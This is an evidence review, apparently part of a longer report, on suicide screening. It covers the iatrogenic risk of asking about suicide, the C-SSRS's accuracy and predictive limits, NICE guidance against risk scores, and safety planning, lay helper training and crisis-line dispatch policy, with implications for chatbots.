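Many professionals worry that asking about suicide can encourage suicidal thoughts. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary care doctors, 23% of whom said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for this reason. In a survey of 103 English GPs, a third believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. Some of the cancer-care staff in *Practitioners' perspective* had the same fear.

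*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known test of whether asking students about suicide leads to suicidal thoughts. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the care itself.) In this randomised trial, 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State filled in two surveys, two days apart. The researchers randomly chose which classes got questions about suicide in the first survey, then asked all the students about suicidal thoughts in the second. Of the students asked about suicide in the first survey, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts in the second, compared with 3.9% of the others (p = .49). The p-value implies that the margin of error on this difference is a little over two percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large increase but not a small one. The two groups' distress straight after the first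 survey differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

Some of the most vulnerable students seemed to do better when asked about suicide. In the classes that got the questions, depressed students were less distressed (p = .01) and students with a past suicide attempt were less suicidal (p = .02) than similar students in the other classes. Dazzi and colleagues report the distress result as if it applied to all the students, which makes the trial's findings sound more favourable than they were.

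*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) describes a similar trial with 443 patients in London who had signs of depression. About half answered questions about suicidal thoughts at the start, while the rest answered questions about health and lifestyle. About two weeks later, the odds of thinking that life was not worth living were 0.88 times as high in the group asked about suicide (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18). The share of that group who had thought of taking their own life fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, but the groups did not differ on such measures at follow-up, so the questions probably didn't cause the fall.

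Reviews of this research agree that there is no sign of harm from asking. None of the 13 papers that Dazzi and colleagues found showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. They also suggest that asking may reduce such thoughts, but this is harder to accept because several of the papers tested more than a question. One evaluated a school education programme, and another a phone call to patients a month after a suicide attempt. Either might help, but the results can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of the rest of the programme or call.

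DeCou and Schumann's meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), also covered 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress. They want more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

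*Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, an article on the mental health research site The Mental Elf, summarizes a 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues that covers 13,192 people. It reports that exposure to suicide-related content made no difference to suicidal thoughts in the seven samples with a comparison group. In four samples, people with such exposure were less likely to report a later suicide attempt. "Exposure" included information and discussion as well as questions, so the difference in attempts may not be due to asking. Ethics committees had approved every study, so participants probably had safeguards that someone answering the same questions alone at home may not have.

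In the letter *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees* (2014), Hubbeling raises a deeper objection to Dazzi's review. Ethics committees fear a death most, but suicide is too rare for studies of this size to measure, so researchers measure suicidal thoughts instead. Dazzi's group agreed that this limits the evidence, but replied that a committee that restricts research should have evidence for doing so. Their answer is reasonable. Not asking is also risky, because nobody can help with suicidal thoughts they don't know about.

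Most of these studies involved only one or two rounds of questions, but a person who talks to a chatbot every night might get the same question dozens of times. The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues, who screened 192 children in Missouri for a year. The children were about ten years old on average. Those with a history of suicidal thoughts answered questions weekly, and their odds of a positive screen stayed flat (odds ratio 0.99 per survey week). Those without such a history answered monthly, and their odds ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), which is only just compatible with no effect. The study also had no comparison group of children who weren't asked.

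Very frequent questions are sometimes unpleasant for adults who are already suicidal. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent four surveys a day for three weeks to 82 people with current suicidal thoughts. The participants' mood ratings didn't worsen, and 69% called the experience positive. But 22% said afterwards that the surveys had lowered their mood, and 18% said the surveys had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects.

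Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had received up to 300 surveys after a hospital stay for a suicide attempt or crisis. Some said the prompts occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though nobody said a prompt had led them to act. Only 27 of 76 people took part in the final follow-up, and the researchers chose the 16 from that group, so those who reacted worst may be missing. Overall, there is good evidence that asking someone about suicide once is safe, but much less reason to ask several times a day.

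### How well does the scale sort people?

The C-SSRS is fairly good at sorting people by their present thoughts and past behaviour, which is easier than forecasting who will attempt suicide. Its developers tested the full scale with data from three studies. Among 237 adults in psychiatric emergency care, the scale identified every past suicide attempt recorded by an older interview, the Columbia Suicide History Form, with no false positives. It also identified 94% of the interrupted attempts and 93% of the abandoned ones. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the C-SSRS took its definitions of behaviour from the older form and the same interviewers used both.

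A tougher test compared the scale with the judgements of independent experts, who read accounts of what happened to 124 teenagers while they were being treated after a suicide attempt. The scale detected every actual or interrupted attempt that the experts identified. Its specificity was 96%, meaning that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the cases without such an attempt. But only 15 of the teenagers had an actual, interrupted or abandoned attempt, so the 100% detection rate is an imprecise estimate.

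Agreement on suicidal thoughts is weaker. Severity ratings correlated at 0.52 (1 is perfect) with a longer measure of suicidal ideation among the teenagers, and at 0.69 among the emergency patients. In a drug trial that excluded teenagers at risk of suicide, the correlation with another questionnaire was 0.36. Clinicians conducted the interviews in all three studies, so the results don't show how well the six-question screener works when a teacher or volunteer asks the questions.

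The most detailed criticism comes from Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan (2014), two of whom hold the copyright on rival scales. They point out that passive thoughts, active thoughts, a method, intent and a plan can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations. The C-SSRS has five categories of ideation, plus "none", so it leaves out 26 of those combinations.

Only some of those combinations are far-fetched. A person with a detailed plan and no intention of carrying it out doesn't fit the screener, because question 3 excludes specific plans and question 5 requires intent. Giddens and colleagues describe a man who decided a year ago to kill himself when his parents die, and who hasn't thought about it lately. If he has made no preparations, he can truthfully answer no to all six questions.

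Giddens and colleagues also object that the scale misses people who think they would be better off dead. Scudder and colleagues report that the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a shorter screen for young people, cover whether the person has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead. The C-SSRS screener has no such question, so it might miss someone who feels like a burden but doesn't wish to die.

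Another complaint applies mainly to the full scale, which labels question 2 "non-specific" suicidal thoughts. An interviewer who takes the label literally might record a no for someone with a specific plan, and then skip the questions about plans. The screener largely avoids this problem because the spoken question is whether the person has thought of killing themselves.

*Comparative Validation of the S-STS, the ISST-Plus, and the C-SSRS*, an exploratory study, found that the S-STS and ISST-Plus agreed closely with each other on active ideation but often disagreed with the C-SSRS. The choice of scale can therefore change which category a person falls into. The other two scales' agreement doesn't show that the C-SSRS is wrong, because the S-STS is Sheehan's own and both scales record all 32 combinations.

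In research that The Mental Elf cites, young people called risk assessment tools inflexible and said they could feel invalidated when the result didn't match their experience. GPs worried that bluntly and insensitively phrased questions would damage their rapport with patients.

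## Can a screen tell who will attempt suicide?

People use the C-SSRS both to recognise what someone is disclosing now and to forecast what that person will do next week or next year, and the two tasks are easy to confuse. When Daniel, the invented patient who wrote a farewell letter to his children, says he has some intention of acting, the nurse learns something important about his state today. She can check her understanding of it by asking him another question, but she can't check a forecast until it is too late to help him.

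The scale's good agreement with older interviews and expert judgements concerns recognition. Its record as a forecast is much weaker.

### How well the C-SSRS forecasts

*Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) followed 18,684 consecutive patients at the only psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm. Staff asked the screener's questions at intake, and the researchers later checked the national register for deaths. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week, 30 within a month and 107 within a year.

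Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, used the full C-SSRS with 804 adults who had come to one of three Swedish hospitals after harming themselves. Within six months, 165 attempted suicide, and ten of those died. The scale has no official total score, so the researchers made one from 0 to 42.

The third study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where nurses routinely use the screener. The hospital puts patients in a "red" tier if they report suicidal intent, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covers 120,398 visits by adults. A recorded suicide attempt followed 205 of them within 30 days.

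Three numbers describe how well a screen performs. Sensitivity is the share flagged among people who later attempt suicide. Specificity is the share not flagged among people who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who later attempt suicide.

| Study and cut-off | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjureberg and colleagues: thoughts of how, or worse | Suicide within 1 week | 56.5% | 75.6% | about 0.2% |
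| Same | Suicide within 1 month | 53.9% | 75.6% | about 0.4% |
| Same | Suicide within 1 year | 41.4% | 75.6% | about 1% |
| Lindh and colleagues: total score above 28.5 | Attempt or suicide within 6 months | 69% | 54% | about 28% |
| Wilimitis and colleagues: red tier | Attempt within 30 days | 53.7% | 97.7% | 3.8% |

The Swedish positive predictive values can be calculated from the studies' other figures. No cut-off that Bjureberg and colleagues tried gave a value above 1.2%. Lindh and colleagues give 69% and 54% in their text, but their table has 55% and 66% for the same cut-off. Either pair means that 28% or 29% of the flagged patients made an attempt, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

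That 28% is arguably the least impressive result in the table, even though it looks like the best. Of all the patients in the study, 20.5% made an attempt, so a high score raised the probability only to about 28%. If you picked one patient who made an attempt and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. At Vanderbilt, a red rating raised the probability from 0.17% to 3.8%, more than twentyfold. Still, 96 of every 100 red ratings were not followed by a recorded attempt, and nearly half of the attempts followed visits without a red rating.

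The scale may do slightly better than these figures suggest. About half of the Stockholm patients in the high-risk group were hospitalized immediately, and any whose lives this saved count as false alarms. Vanderbilt's researchers identified attempts from diagnosis codes in the hospital's own records, so they would have missed anyone who went elsewhere or told nobody. But the Stockholm team chose its cut-off after seeing the results, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is, and had to estimate missing ratings for about a fifth of its patients.

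The Swedish self-harm study also shows why the severity of suicidal thoughts can be a poor guide among people who are already very unwell. About 86% of the patients had reached one of the top two levels in the previous month, so the rating barely separated them. A screen can also miss people who are already in crisis. Twenty-nine patients denied having any suicidal thoughts in that month, but 12 of them had just attempted suicide. They may have been hiding their thoughts, or the impulse may have passed so quickly that they didn't count it.

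### The wider record

Other forecasting methods have similar problems. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, covered 365 studies from 50 years of research. It found that prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time. But the average study lasted nearly ten years, so the findings are less informative about the next few days, the period a crisis worker most needs to know about. The studies also rarely combined several risk factors.

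*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, statistical scores and biological tests. Of the people these instruments classed as high risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves again. In the better-designed evaluations, the figure for self-harm was 16.1%. About 16% of all people treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year, so the high-risk label seemed to add almost no information about who would do so.

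None of the 15 instruments assessed in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* met its fairly lenient standard of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Asking people directly may work at least as well as scoring them. According to *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, clinicians and patients in an English study predicted repeat self-harm better than the risk scales did.

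Franklin's group hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many factors. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a later review that found 17 statistical models classified people accurately overall but had "near zero" accuracy in predicting a future suicide. Both findings can be true because suicide is rare.

### Why a good test still gives mostly false alarms

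Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom will soon attempt suicide, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. This hypothetical test is much better overall than anything in the table above.

The test catches 90 of the 100 people and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900 users, which is 49,995 people. The total number of flags is 50,085, and only 90 of them are right:

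90 ÷ 50,085 ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.2%.

A flagged user has roughly a 1 in 556 chance of attempting suicide soon. That is eighteen times the risk of a randomly chosen user, so the flag is informative. But anyone who treated each flag as an emergency would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching all 100 people would add only ten correct flags to about 50,000. Higher specificity would help much more. At 99.9%, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 people instead of 49,995, and about 8% of the flags would be right. No study described here comes close to that specificity while catching 90% of attempts.

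Psychiatrists have known about this problem for decades. Carter and colleagues repeat a calculation by Pokorny, who imagined using a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a psychiatric ward where 500 in every 100,000 patients die by suicide each year. Even there, only a third of the patients the test flagged would die by suicide that year.

A negative result can also mislead, because most of the reassurance it seems to offer comes from how rare suicide attempts are. In the chatbot example, 99.999% of users without a flag will not soon attempt suicide, but the same is true of 99.99% of all users.

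Recognizing current suicidal intent has the same problem. If the invented test looked instead for the 0.15% of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 such users in a million, but about 97% of its flags would still be wrong. But a chatbot can follow up this kind of flag by asking what the person meant, and a novelist, for example, can explain that the farewell letter belongs to a character. A person's answer can't settle what they will do next month in the same way.

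The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on what is done for people who screen positive. Carter's group argues that involuntary admission would need a very high positive predictive value, because it is intrusive and costly and may not prevent suicide. A lower value could be enough for a brief treatment that is unlikely to harm anyone. Bjureberg and colleagues likewise recommend the screener only for decisions where false alarms are tolerable, such as whom to assess more fully or offer a follow-up call.

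### England's guidance against risk scores

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells staff not to use risk tools, or low, medium and high risk categories, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. This rules out the usual reading of the C-SSRS screener, in which a yes to question 1 or 2 alone means low risk, a yes to question 3 means moderate risk, and a yes to any of questions 4 to 6 means high risk.

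NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. Its members thought the tools predicted poorly. They had seen services refuse treatment to people who weren't "high" risk, and feared this led to more self-harm and distress. They also thought putting people in categories made their risk look fixed, so staff might miss a new danger. Non-specialists in particular tended to consider "risk" separately from everything else in the person's life.

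NICE wants mental health professionals to write a risk formulation instead of scoring risk. A formulation describes the person's difficulties, strengths and circumstances, and leads to a plan. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in 2025, gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. His risk rises when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. He is close to his brother and finds exercise helpful. Staff can use each of these facts to plan his care, which a rating of "medium risk" would not help them do.

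NHS England extended the policy from people who have self-harmed to everyone in mental health care. Its guidance calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable", because suicidal impulses can change within minutes and many people who act on them had no plan shortly before. Practitioners may still ask specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans, but only as part of a broader conversation.

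According to the guidance, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day, five of whom are in contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk. *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service* reported a similar pattern in Australia, among 68 people who had contact with a service in the month before they died. About 70% had received a formal risk assessment. Staff had classified 75% as low risk and nobody as high risk.

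These figures are a strong argument against sending people away because of a low rating. They are weaker evidence that the ratings are uninformative, because most patients get a low rating. Suppose a service rates 9,500 patients as low risk and 500 as higher risk, and eight of the first group and two of the second die. Then 80% of the deaths are in the low-risk group, as in the English figure, but a patient in the higher-risk group was almost five times as likely to die. Even so, a service that helped only the higher-risk group would have neglected eight of the ten people who died.

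The policy has wide professional support. In *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025), the Royal College of Psychiatrists welcomes the move away from tick-box assessments. Mughal, Burton and colleagues, who sat on the NICE committee, write in *New guidance for self-harm* (2023) that the tools give clinicians false reassurance. Some critics want the guidance to go further. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk* (2025), Huber, Greiner and colleagues object to the term "risk formulation" because it may preserve the idea that clinicians can assess and manage each person's risk of suicide.

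### The case for keeping the tools

The most substantial reply is *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (2026), by the Oxford psychiatry researchers Seyedsalehi and Fazel. They point out that NICE's evidence review included only two studies. Both compared risk assessments by different kinds of staff, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and neither tested whether using a tool helps or harms patients. NICE admitted that the studies did not meet its own inclusion criteria and used them as the best evidence available.

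The review was so small partly because NICE looked for studies of how tools affect patients, which are scarce throughout medicine. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that NICE should have considered the large existing literature on how accurately tools predict suicide. Instead the committee relied mainly on its own experience to conclude that the tools predict poorly, do more harm than good and waste money. It then decided it didn't need to recommend further research. NHS England applied the result to a much larger group of patients without a new evidence review.

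They take the danger of refusing care seriously. But clinicians without tools also turn patients away, and nobody has measured whether tools make this more common. Hart, Lignou and Fazel argue in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment* that mental health services can't give everyone the best treatment immediately, so someone has to decide who goes first. A fair evaluation would compare a tool with the way staff decide now.

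Hart and colleagues' main example is age. In the year after going to an English emergency department for self-harm, men aged 55 and over die by suicide at a rate of 1,874 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 309 for men aged 15 to 24. Yet older people are less likely to get a referral to specialist services. A tool that included age might correct for this more consistently than a busy doctor would. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reproduce old biases in the data.

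Seyedsalehi and Fazel want prediction models tested in trials before hospitals adopt them. They describe one trial under way in American mental health clinics that will measure whether using a model changes the rate of suicide attempts. Fazel helped develop one family of these tools, as their paper discloses, including OxSATS, an online calculator that estimates a person's risk of suicide in the 12 months after self-harm. Cockburn and Large tried OxSATS on eight illustrative cases in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools*, and they urge caution. The other side has commitments too. Nav Kapur, whose research underpins the NHS England guidance, sat on the NICE committee and is one of Carter's co-authors.

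The criticism of NICE's process is convincing. A committee with almost no direct evidence could have advised caution and asked for trials. But adding the evidence on accuracy, as Seyedsalehi and Fazel propose, would not have supported the older scales, because that evidence includes Carter's meta-analysis. Their argument is stronger where help is scarce and someone must choose who gets it first than where a service could offer something to everyone.

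### American practice

American hospitals still screen widely. Vanderbilt introduced the C-SSRS for screening in 2018 to meet the requirements of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Wilimitis and colleagues cite research in which universal screening in emergency departments nearly doubled the number of adults whom staff identified as at risk. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense issued a 2024 guideline that describes screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. But the departments consider the effects of statistical prediction models on suicide unknown, and they make these models a research priority.

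The two countries disagree less about whether to ask about suicide than about what to do with the answers. English guidance also recommends that clinicians ask openly. At Vanderbilt, however, the answers place each patient in a green, yellow, orange or red tier, and software recommends a response to staff for every tier except green. NICE would object if the tier decided who got care. Risk group did not decide this in Stockholm, where 28% of the patients in the screener's low-risk group were admitted to hospital straight after a full assessment.

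Vanderbilt also tested whether a computer model could improve on the questions. The model used patients' records, including diagnoses, medication and past visits. Among the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, combining the model with the C-SSRS answers raised the positive predictive value for an attempt within 30 days from 0.5% to about 1.4%, while sensitivity rose only slightly, from 76.6% to at most 79.5%. More than 98 of every 100 people the combination flagged did not attempt suicide within 30 days.

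### What a chatbot can do with an answer

A chatbot can use a disclosure to decide what to ask or offer next without predicting whether the user will attempt suicide. If a user says she wishes she wouldn't wake up, the natural next step is to ask whether she has thought about killing herself. If she says she intends to act tonight, she needs urgent help whatever her risk score.

A low rating should never be a reason to withhold care. If the same user says she hasn't thought of killing herself, she has reported only passive ideation. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that she is safe, and she may not have told the truth. The chatbot should still reply with sympathy and offer help, and it should ask again if she later says something more worrying.

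The best argument for sorting people by risk is that help is scarce. A hospital with one free bed has to choose between patients, but a chatbot can give a careful answer to everyone who seems distressed, so the argument hardly applies to its replies. It does apply when human help is limited, for example if a company has staff who review flagged conversations. They could reasonably use a risk score to decide which conversation to read first, as long as the people further down the list still get help.

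A more intrusive response is harder to justify with a forecast. In the invented example, asking all 50,085 flagged users how they are would be a minor intrusion, and most of the 49,995 false alarms would end with a slightly puzzled reply. Sending the police to all of them would mean 49,995 visits to people who were not about to attempt suicide, and the ten people the test missed would get no visit.

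## What do crisis workers do once they know someone is suicidal?

When Daniel tells the nurse that he has some intention of acting on his suicidal thoughts, she can start helping him without predicting whether he will attempt suicide. She makes a safety plan with him, looks for ways to make his home safer and connects him with further help. A crisis line counsellor would do much the same, but could also send emergency services to him.

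Clinicians once commonly asked patients for a "no-suicide contract", a spoken or written promise not to attempt suicide. *Safety Planning*, a review of practice at hospital discharge, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour. They may lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts so as not to disappoint the clinician. A contract also includes no steps for the patient to follow when they feel like breaking it.

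### Making a safety plan

The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed the most widely used safety plan. It has six parts: warning signs, coping strategies, distractions, personal supports, professional supports and a safe environment. The person begins with what they can do alone and turns to other people if that isn't enough. Anyone in immediate danger should skip the early steps and get help. *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a guide for counsellors at the American crisis line 988 Lifeline, includes the same six parts.

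The nurse begins Daniel's plan by asking what was happening in the hours before he wrote the letter to his children. He says he had stopped answering his sister Ruth's messages and was lying awake, telling himself the children would manage better without him. She writes these down as his warning signs, in his own words.

Next she asks what he could do by himself when he notices them. Daniel suggests the gym. She asks whether anything might get in the way, and he realises that it closes at ten, while his worst hours come after midnight. They choose something he can do at home instead. By the end of the appointment, the plan reads:

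1. **Warning signs:** I stop answering Ruth. I lie awake thinking the children would be better off.
2. **Things I can do alone:** Have a shower. Put on the radio comedy I know by heart.
3. **People and places that take my mind off it:** The café by the library. Football on Thursdays.
4. **People I can tell:** Ruth, at any hour. Imran, from my old job.
5. **Professionals:** The clinic during the day. 988 at night.
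6. **Making home safer:** Ruth comes over this evening and takes away what we talked about. She keeps it until the nurse and I agree that I can have it back.

Parts 3 and 4 both involve other people. Daniel can play football without telling anyone how he feels, but he would call Ruth to tell her.

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. In Daniel's plan, the number is half of one line. By itself, it wouldn't help him notice a crisis starting or make his home safer.

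Counsellors find it hard to fit a full safety plan into a phone call. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* reports interviews with 28 crisis-line workers, most of whom thought safety planning was valuable. One said it would be fantastic to go through the whole plan "if you really could get an ideal call".

### Do safety plans prevent suicide attempts?

In the best-known study, Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared American veterans who got usual care with veterans who made a safety plan in an emergency department and then received follow-up phone calls. According to the review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, the safety-planning group had about half as much suicidal behaviour over the next six months, and twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

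The review incorrectly describes this study as a randomised trial. The researchers did not assign the veterans at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The veterans with plans also got the calls, so the study can't show how much the plans contributed.

A later trial was randomised, but by department rather than by patient. Eight emergency departments screened more adults for suicide risk and made more safety plans, and suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits fell by 43%. This result also can't be credited to the plans alone, because the departments changed their screening at the same time.

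The same review cites a meta-analysis that happens to give the same percentage. Adults who received safety planning had a 43% lower risk of attempting suicide or dying by it (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The analysis pooled six studies with 3,536 participants, including the veterans. Its results imply that for every 16 people who make a plan, one fewer goes on to suicidal behaviour. Clinicians made all the plans, nearly always in person. Three of the studies also measured suicidal thoughts, and their combined results showed no statistically significant effect on them.

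Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias. Two didn't randomise at all, and two assigned people by national identification number, which lets staff work out in advance who will get the treatment. There were also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, House (2022) called the researchers "too sanguine" about having shown that safety planning works. The researchers accepted in their *Authors' reply* that the issues he raised were important but stood by their overall conclusions. House's caution seems right about the size of the effect, which could be much smaller than 43%.

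The results for young people are less encouraging. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) includes five studies of safety planning used by itself. In those studies, safety planning was not associated with fewer suicide attempts, less suicidal ideation or fewer return visits to hospital. The studies were few and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

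Follow-up contact may explain part of the difference. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, reports that safety planning appeared to work better with phone calls or coordinated referrals than alone. *Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (2017), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that only one approach significantly reduced deaths, WHO's "brief intervention and contact", in which staff keep in touch with people after a short initial session. In three trials of this approach with 2,028 people, the odds of suicide were about 80% lower than in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.20, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.42). The best-supported practice is therefore to make a safety plan and then check how the person is doing, although no study described here separates the effects of the two.

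Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they had called the crisis line. Two-thirds had made a plan with the counsellor for any future crisis. Of these, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of callers without such a plan. But about 41% of all the callers had thought about suicide since the call, and those with a plan were not significantly less likely to have done so. The callers weren't randomly assigned to make plans, and counsellors may have found it easier to finish a plan with callers they were getting on well with.

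### Putting distance between a person and the means of harm

In the sixth part of the plan, the helper tactfully asks whether the person can easily get at whatever they have thought of using, and explains that suicidal feelings can rise and fall quickly, so a delay gives the worst of them time to pass. They agree on who will take the item away, when, and for how long. Helpers usually present this as a temporary step that the person chooses, since someone who feels policed may stop talking.

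When a worried relative or other third party calls, the 988 Lifeline guide recommends checking whether the caller is willing and able to remove the person's access to lethal means. The caller may also be able to watch the person closely until a professional sees them, or take them to one.

The strongest evidence that limiting access to lethal methods saves lives comes from whole populations rather than counselling sessions. In several countries, the overall suicide rate has fallen after a common and highly lethal method became harder to access, because many people did not turn to another. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so getting someone through a crisis often has a lasting benefit.

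A conversation may not achieve what a national policy does, because the person still has to carry out the arrangement. Young people in emergency departments who felt less able to use parts of their safety plan, including restricting access to lethal means, later made more suicide attempts. This is consistent with a protective effect, but young people in a worse state may also have felt less confident about everything.

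### What lay helpers learn to do

Three widely taught courses show people without clinical training how to help someone who is suicidal. They differ mainly in how much the helper does before a professional takes over.

| Course | What the helper does | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), an hour or two | Asks about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and guides them to it | Mostly trainees' knowledge and confidence |
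| Mental Health First Aid for the suicidal person, about half a day | Asks about suicidal thoughts and plans, listens and encourages professional help; doesn't promise secrecy or argue that suicide is wrong | Trainees' beliefs, confidence and accounts of what they did |
| Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), two days | Explores the person's reasons for dying and for living, makes a plan for immediate safety and connects them with further help | Trainees' skills and, in a trial on crisis lines, how callers fared |

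Saltz and Leibowicz illustrate QPR with "are you thinking of hurting yourself?", which is more ambiguous than the C-SSRS question about killing oneself.

*Effects of the Mental Health First Aid for the suicidal person course* compares what trainees said they did before the course and six months after it. In those six months, 58.9% had helped a suicidal person. Trainees became more likely to ask directly about suicide and about plans to act, and less likely to involve other people. That last change might mean they felt able to handle more by themselves, or that they failed to bring in someone who was needed. The researchers surveyed only the helpers, so they can't tell which.

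Evaluations like this one show that training can change what helpers do, but not that it reduces suicide attempts. Suicide attempts also depend on whether the person gets further help after the conversation and whether that help works.

### Passing someone on

Many people don't use the referral they get. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers to the American crisis line whom counsellors had referred to health care. When researchers interviewed them about two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. The figure was 76.7% among callers already in treatment and 26.1% among those who weren't. People without insurance were also much less likely to go. In the more recent interviews by Gould and colleagues, callers who got a mental health referral did not rate the call as more helpful than other callers did, and they were no less likely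 to have suicidal thoughts afterwards.

A warm handover is meant to close this gap. The 988 rules set no separate threshold for one but encourage several versions. If a father calls about his daughter, for example, the counsellor can bring her into a three-way call. If she is in treatment but can't or won't tell her therapist that she is suicidal, the counsellor and the father can call the therapist together, provided he has the number. Counsellors can also arrange for a mobile crisis team of mental health workers to visit the person, and can offer a follow-up call.

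The evidence that crisis interventions get people to appointments is stronger than the evidence that they prevent suicide. In one randomised trial, 92% of young people who received a crisis intervention with their families, including safety planning, got follow-up care, compared with 76% of those given usual care. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that crisis centres lack meaningful data on what support callers received after a referral and how their mental health changed.

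### Sending emergency services

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days or have done anything to harm themselves today. The accompanying guide recommends asking within roughly the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a text chat. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability and what protects them (their "buffers"). The criteria for active rescue are much stricter than those for this assessment.

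A risk is "imminent" if the counsellor believes the person will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counsellor must first look for the least invasive way to keep the person safe, such as a safety plan or a friend who can take them to hospital. Some people agree to an ambulance. If the person can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or an attempt is already under way, the policy requires counsellors who have tried less invasive options to request emergency services, with or without the person's consent. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and must review every dispatch afterwards.

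The rules exist partly because crisis lines once did too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened in on calls. The crisis lines sent emergency services to only six of the 33 callers (18%) who had an attempt in progress. By 2012, in a study of eight centres, the share was about 77%.

Most calls don't lead to an emergency dispatch. Between late 2019 and September 2023, participating centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls, and did so without the caller's consent on about 0.8%. Dispatches were much more common for callers at imminent risk. About a quarter of these callers agreed to one, and another quarter had one without their consent. The figures for imminent risk are approximate because centres recorded it separately from dispatches, and not every centre took part.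 Rates have also varied between centres. In 2007, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%.

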